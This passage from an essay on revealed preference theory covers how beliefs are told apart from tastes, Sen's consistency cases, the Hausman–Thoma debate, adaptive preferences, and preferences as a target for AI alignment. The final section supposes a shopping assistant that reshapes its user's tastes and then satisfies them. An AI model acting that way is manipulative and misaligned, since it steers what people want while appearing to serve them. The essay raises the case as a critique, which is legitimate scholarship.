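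Raters would produce the same 44% if they understood both answers and slightly preferred the confident one, or if they preferred the correct answer but tended to pick the one they liked less. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, the comparisons alone are not enough to separate what raters want from how they judge.

Some of the remedies for inverse reinforcement learning also apply here. If trainers record who made each choice and repeat some comparisons, they can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who slip, since people with firm preferences will give the same answer twice. This does not reveal errors that raters share, but trainers can find those by including comparisons between answers they have already verified, such as tested programs or computer-checked proofs. They can then estimate how often confident mistakes fool raters, much as Shah and colleagues learned a demonstrator's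 biases from tasks with known rewards. But to correct the other ratings, they must assume that raters judge answers the same way when nobody can check them.

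## Whether a recovered preference is a value

An observer who has recovered someone's ranking without error knows which of any two options she would choose, but the ranking may still be a poor guide to what she values. For example, a thirsty woman who mistakes poison for water and drinks it has chosen poison over thirst, but she does not want to die.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a milder case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will mispredict what she eats at her next lunch. Beliefs belong to what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, so behaviour alone cannot always separate them from tastes, though with enough structure it sometimes can.

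### Separating beliefs from tastes

Carol and Dana each divide their savings between cash, which keeps its value, and a share that will either double or halve. Carol is less averse to risk than Dana but also less optimistic about the share. At today's price, they hold the same portfolio.

| | Carol | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of ending up with x | log x | −1/x |
| Chance she gives the share of doubling | 50% | 67% |
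| Savings she puts in the share | 50% | 50% |
| The same, if the share costs a fifth more but its possible payoffs are unchanged | 11% | 33% |
| What would suit her tastes if the true chance were 40% | 20% | 10% |

An observer who sees only today's portfolios cannot tell Carol from Dana, but one who also sees how they respond to the change in price can. An adviser who knew that the true chance was 40% would need to tell them apart because, given their tastes, Carol should hold twice as much as Dana.

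Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, work out when this succeeds in general. Their investor consumes x₀ today and xₛ tomorrow if state s occurs. She maximises

u(x₀) + β Σ πₛu(xₛ),

where πₛ is the probability she gives to state s and β is her discount factor. The observer sees how her consumption and her holdings change with prices and wealth, but doesn't know her utility, her probabilities, what she expects to earn or what she expects the assets to pay.

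A 2015 working-paper version by Kubler and Polemarchakis gives the argument in full. The observer first learns u from the way she trades consumption today for assets. This works if u is analytic, meaning that its shape near one level of consumption determines its shape everywhere. At her best portfolio, each asset a satisfies

qₐu′(x₀) = β Σ πₛrₐₛu′(xₛ),

where qₐ is the asset's price, rₐₛ is its payoff in state s, and u′ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Once the observer knows u, the left-hand side is a known function of her portfolio. The right-hand side adds up one curve for each state, with weights that contain her probabilities. If no curve is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of weights can fit.

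The curves are not always independent. If the share were Carol's only way to save and she had no other income, she would invest the fraction β/(1 + β) of her wealth in it, or 47% if β is 0.9, whatever she thought it would pay. Similarly, a saver with utility −e^(−x) has an aversion to risk that does not depend on her wealth. If she can buy only a safe asset, she saves the same amount whether she is certain to earn 1 next year or expects 0.5 or 2.05 with equal probability. A safe asset is enough, however, if the extra utility from a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does for both Carol and Dana.

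No finite record determines the beliefs exactly, as with preferences over baskets. In the supplement to the 2017 paper, Kübler and Polemarchakis prove that beliefs fitted to the record converge to the true ones as the observations become dense, if the conditions for identification hold.

These results assume that the investor maximises expected utility, has the same tastes in every state, and keeps the same beliefs while prices change. The last assumption fails if the investor takes a rising price as a sign that other people know something. The results also do not help with the woman who drank the poison, because she makes only one such choice, and the observer would do better to ask what she thought was in the glass.

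### When two options count as the same

Beliefs can also make consistent choices look inconsistent. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders fish from a menu of fish and steak. The waiter then adds that frog's legs and fried snails are available, and the diner switches to steak. This violates Chernoff's condition, under which someone who picks x over y from a menu should not pick y over x when more options are added. But the diner has a good reason to switch. He believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and he doesn't trust a bad restaurant to cook steak well.

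In Amartya Sen's best-known case, a guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. He would have taken an apple if there had been two, even though the second apple would have given him no new information. Sen concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

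One reply is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two apples, so the guest's choices do not conflict. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) shows that if the observer takes this to its limit and includes the whole menu in the description of every option, no choices can violate any of the consistency conditions. No option then appears on two menus, so the theory is compatible with any behaviour.

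Chains of revealed preference would also break. The chain from A to D relied on the shopper passing over E when she bought A, and later buying E when she could have had F. If E in a month when she can afford A is a different option from E in a month when she can't, the two purchases no longer have an option in common, so A is not revealed preferred to F.

As a middle course, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend counting two choices of the same thing as different options only if they differ in a way that matters to the person. For the guest, an apple from a tray with two apples is then the same option as an apple from a tray with three. If he takes an apple from one tray and a pear from the other, his choices are inconsistent. Choices can therefore contradict the theory again, but the observer has to know about the guest's manners to describe his options.

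Other economists have tried to build norms into the theory as prohibitions. Bossert and Suzumura assume that a person first rules out whatever a norm forbids and then picks the best of what is left. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people weigh norms against other things. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear.

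Sen's point therefore still holds after the options are redescribed. When choices violate a consistency condition, the observer can conclude only that the options were described incorrectly, that the person chose inconsistently, or both. Describing a basket by its kilograms of meat and vegetables is reasonable for predicting grocery purchases. It is much less clear what the description of a job, a school or a medical treatment should include, and an observer who leaves out something the person cares about will recover a ranking of the wrong things.

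### Whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choice

Philosophers of economics disagree about what the recovered ranking describes. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists do not and cannot define preferences by choices, though some say they do. He holds that a preference is a state of mind that leads to a choice only together with beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, holds that economists can treat preferences as patterns of choice if they allow a little psychology into their descriptions of the options.

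In an example from Francesco Guala, two diners both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. On Hausman's view, this false belief leads Tony to choose against his preference. Thoma would say that Tony chose from a menu that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants.

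Beck reports that Thoma sets two conditions for describing options. The description must agree with the agent's beliefs about what her actions involve and lead to, and it must include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. Beck objects to the second condition. If a feature changes what someone chooses, the natural explanation is that she cares about it, so an economist who applies this condition is using information about her motives without calling it that.

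In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman adds that on Thoma's account an observer can no longer tell what Tony chose just by watching him. He also points out that people have preferences about matters they do not decide. A voter doesn't choose the winner, yet economists explain her vote by her preference between the candidates. A player in a game has to consider outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. If preferences were only patterns in a person's own choices, the player would have none over these outcomes.

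A defender of revealed preference could appeal to what people would choose if the decision were theirs. Hausman replies that a claim about a hypothetical choice is a prediction, and that making it means attributing to the person a current disposition to choose a certain way if she came to believe she had the choice. In his view, that disposition is already a state of mind.

Thoma's account suits many of economists' purposes. Most of their evidence is choices, and they often want to predict further choices without a theory of how people make up their minds. The account also covers agents without minds. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that economists can attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots, so Hausman's own view applies only to people. An observer needs only a pattern of choices to attribute preferences to the radar that divided its time among drones.

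Even for prediction, though, the pattern may be misleading. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes someone who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Beck imagines an observer who sees her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything this observer sees, but wrongly predicts that she will drink coffee before an important meeting.

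Hausman has the better case on the question of value. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, recovering it shows what someone does, and we need a further argument to connect that to what matters to her. The connection is closer on Hausman's view, because a preference takes into account everything she considers relevant to the choice, including her moral commitments. But what she prefers may still differ from what is good for her. For example, she can prefer that one party control the Senate even if she knows it won't affect her own life.

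### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford retells a joke in which a man passing a car dealership says he would like a sports car, and his friend, an economist, replies that he wouldn't, or he would have bought one. Stafford complains that revealed preference treats people's responses to their circumstances as what they really want. But the economist in the joke misapplies the theory. If the man could not afford the car, the fact that he didn't buy it reveals nothing about whether he wants it, just as the shopper revealed nothing about D in months when D cost more than her budget.

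The objection is harder to answer when circumstances change the preference itself. Suppose a shopper comes to like whatever is cheap. At any prices she maximises

x₁^a · x₂^(1−a), with a = p₂/(p₁ + p₂),

so she spends a share a of her budget on meat. When meat costs the same as vegetables, she weights them equally. When it costs three times as much, her taste for it fades and she spends only a quarter of her budget on it.

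Her purchases never form a cycle. At all prices, she buys exactly what a shopper with the fixed utility √x₁ + √x₂ would buy. That utility meets the conditions of the chain theorem, so with varied enough prices, chains will reveal every strict preference it implies. They will eventually rank (9, 1.1) above (4, 4), by 4.05 to 4. But when the two goods cost the same, she prefers (4, 4), by 16 to 9.9 on the scale x₁x₂. She prefers (9, 1.1) only when vegetables cost more than about 1.6 times as much as meat. The observer has recovered a complete, consistent ranking that she does not hold at any prices.

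The recovered utility still predicts her purchases perfectly, but it does not show which basket would leave her better off. The theorem requires prices to vary, and here that variation changes the tastes the observer is trying to measure.

It is also unclear which of a person's tastes should count. When meat becomes expensive, one person might learn something by discovering that she loves vegetables. Another might stop wanting meat because she has given up hope of affording it, which may be a loss. The two could make identical purchases, so an observer needs to know how their tastes changed.

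Addiction raises the same question. A smoker may buy cigarettes so regularly that her choices satisfy GARP, and yet wish that she did not want them. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled an addict as someone who foresees how smoking today will increase her appetite for it tomorrow. An observer can then include past smoking in the state and infer a reward function as for any other sequential behaviour. But this assumes that she is carrying out a plan she endorses. If she also pays for a programme that makes cigarettes harder to get, her choice to limit her own options is evidence against that assumption.

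We can't observe choices on some matters. Nobody buys a stable climate or the survival of a species at a range of prices, so we can't get the dense observations that the chain theorem requires. An experimenter can ask about such matters in a questionnaire, but nothing depends on the answers, and the experimenter has to assume that people would choose as they say.

### Judging welfare from inconsistent choices

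Economists still need a way to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one in 2008 that relies on choices without assuming they are consistent. They count x as better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses y over x and sometimes x over y, neither counts as better.

For the person who plans to wait until day 31 for $110 but takes $100 on day 30, the criterion leaves the two payments unranked, because she has chosen each over the other.

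The resulting ranking cannot run in a circle if the record includes a choice from every finite menu. The woman who bought tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea shows why. When all three drinks are on offer, she has to pick one. If she picks tea, she has chosen it when cocoa was available, so cocoa no longer counts as better than tea, and the circle is broken.

Because the criterion assumes so little, it may rank very few options. It cannot rank the polite guest's apple and pear unless the observer first redescribes them. It can also rank options wrongly when someone makes the same mistake every time. If Sam always took wasabi for avocado cream and chose it over bread, the criterion would count the wasabi as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but identifying them takes evidence from outside the choices, as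 Sen argued. The criterion also does not correct for adapted tastes, because the choices of the shopper who comes to like whatever is cheap never conflict.

### Preferences as a target for AI

Researchers who want AI systems to act in accordance with human values often aim to satisfy human preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out four theses behind this practice and reject them. Two of these are that an AI system acting for one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system acting for many people should do the same for their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating preferences as basic, whether as a description of what people value, as evidence about it or as a standard for how to act. They would instead have the people affected negotiate norms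 suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of an assistant, and hold the system to those norms.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels, from a passing wish to a long-term commitment, and that it is unclear which level a system should satisfy. It adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. A high score for satisfying preferences therefore does not show whether a system respected what people wanted or shaped what they came to want. For example, a shopping assistant could change its user's tastes, as prices did with the shopper whose tastes adapt, and then satisfy the new tastes perfectly.

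Defenders of the preference approach can reply that they know about these problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself acknowledges that proponents such as Stuart Russell have discussed preference change, antisocial preferences, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour and combining them across many people. On this view, the problems are reasons to build a better account of preferences, with room for uncertainty about them, rather than to abandon preferences as the target.

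The strength of that reply depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are patterns of choice, the critics are right that a system could match them exactly and still serve someone badly, as the cases of Sam and the adapting shopper show. If they are evaluations of everything a person considers relevant, as Hausman argues, they already include her moral commitments, and it is harder to say what a system aimed at satisfying them would leave out. But Hausman also thinks no one has a complete ranking of this kind, because working one out would take more knowledge and thought than people are capable of. The system would have to fill in many of the missing comparisons itself.

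An AI system that follows the norms of its role still needs to learn what people want. Suppose it manages savings for Carol and Dana and knows that the share's true chance of doubling is 40%. A good adviser has a duty to tell them both, even though each would otherwise keep putting half her savings in the share. That duty comes from the adviser's role, not from their past choices. But once they accept the figure, the system still needs to know how each of them feels about risk to decide whether to hold 20% or 10% of her savings in the share.
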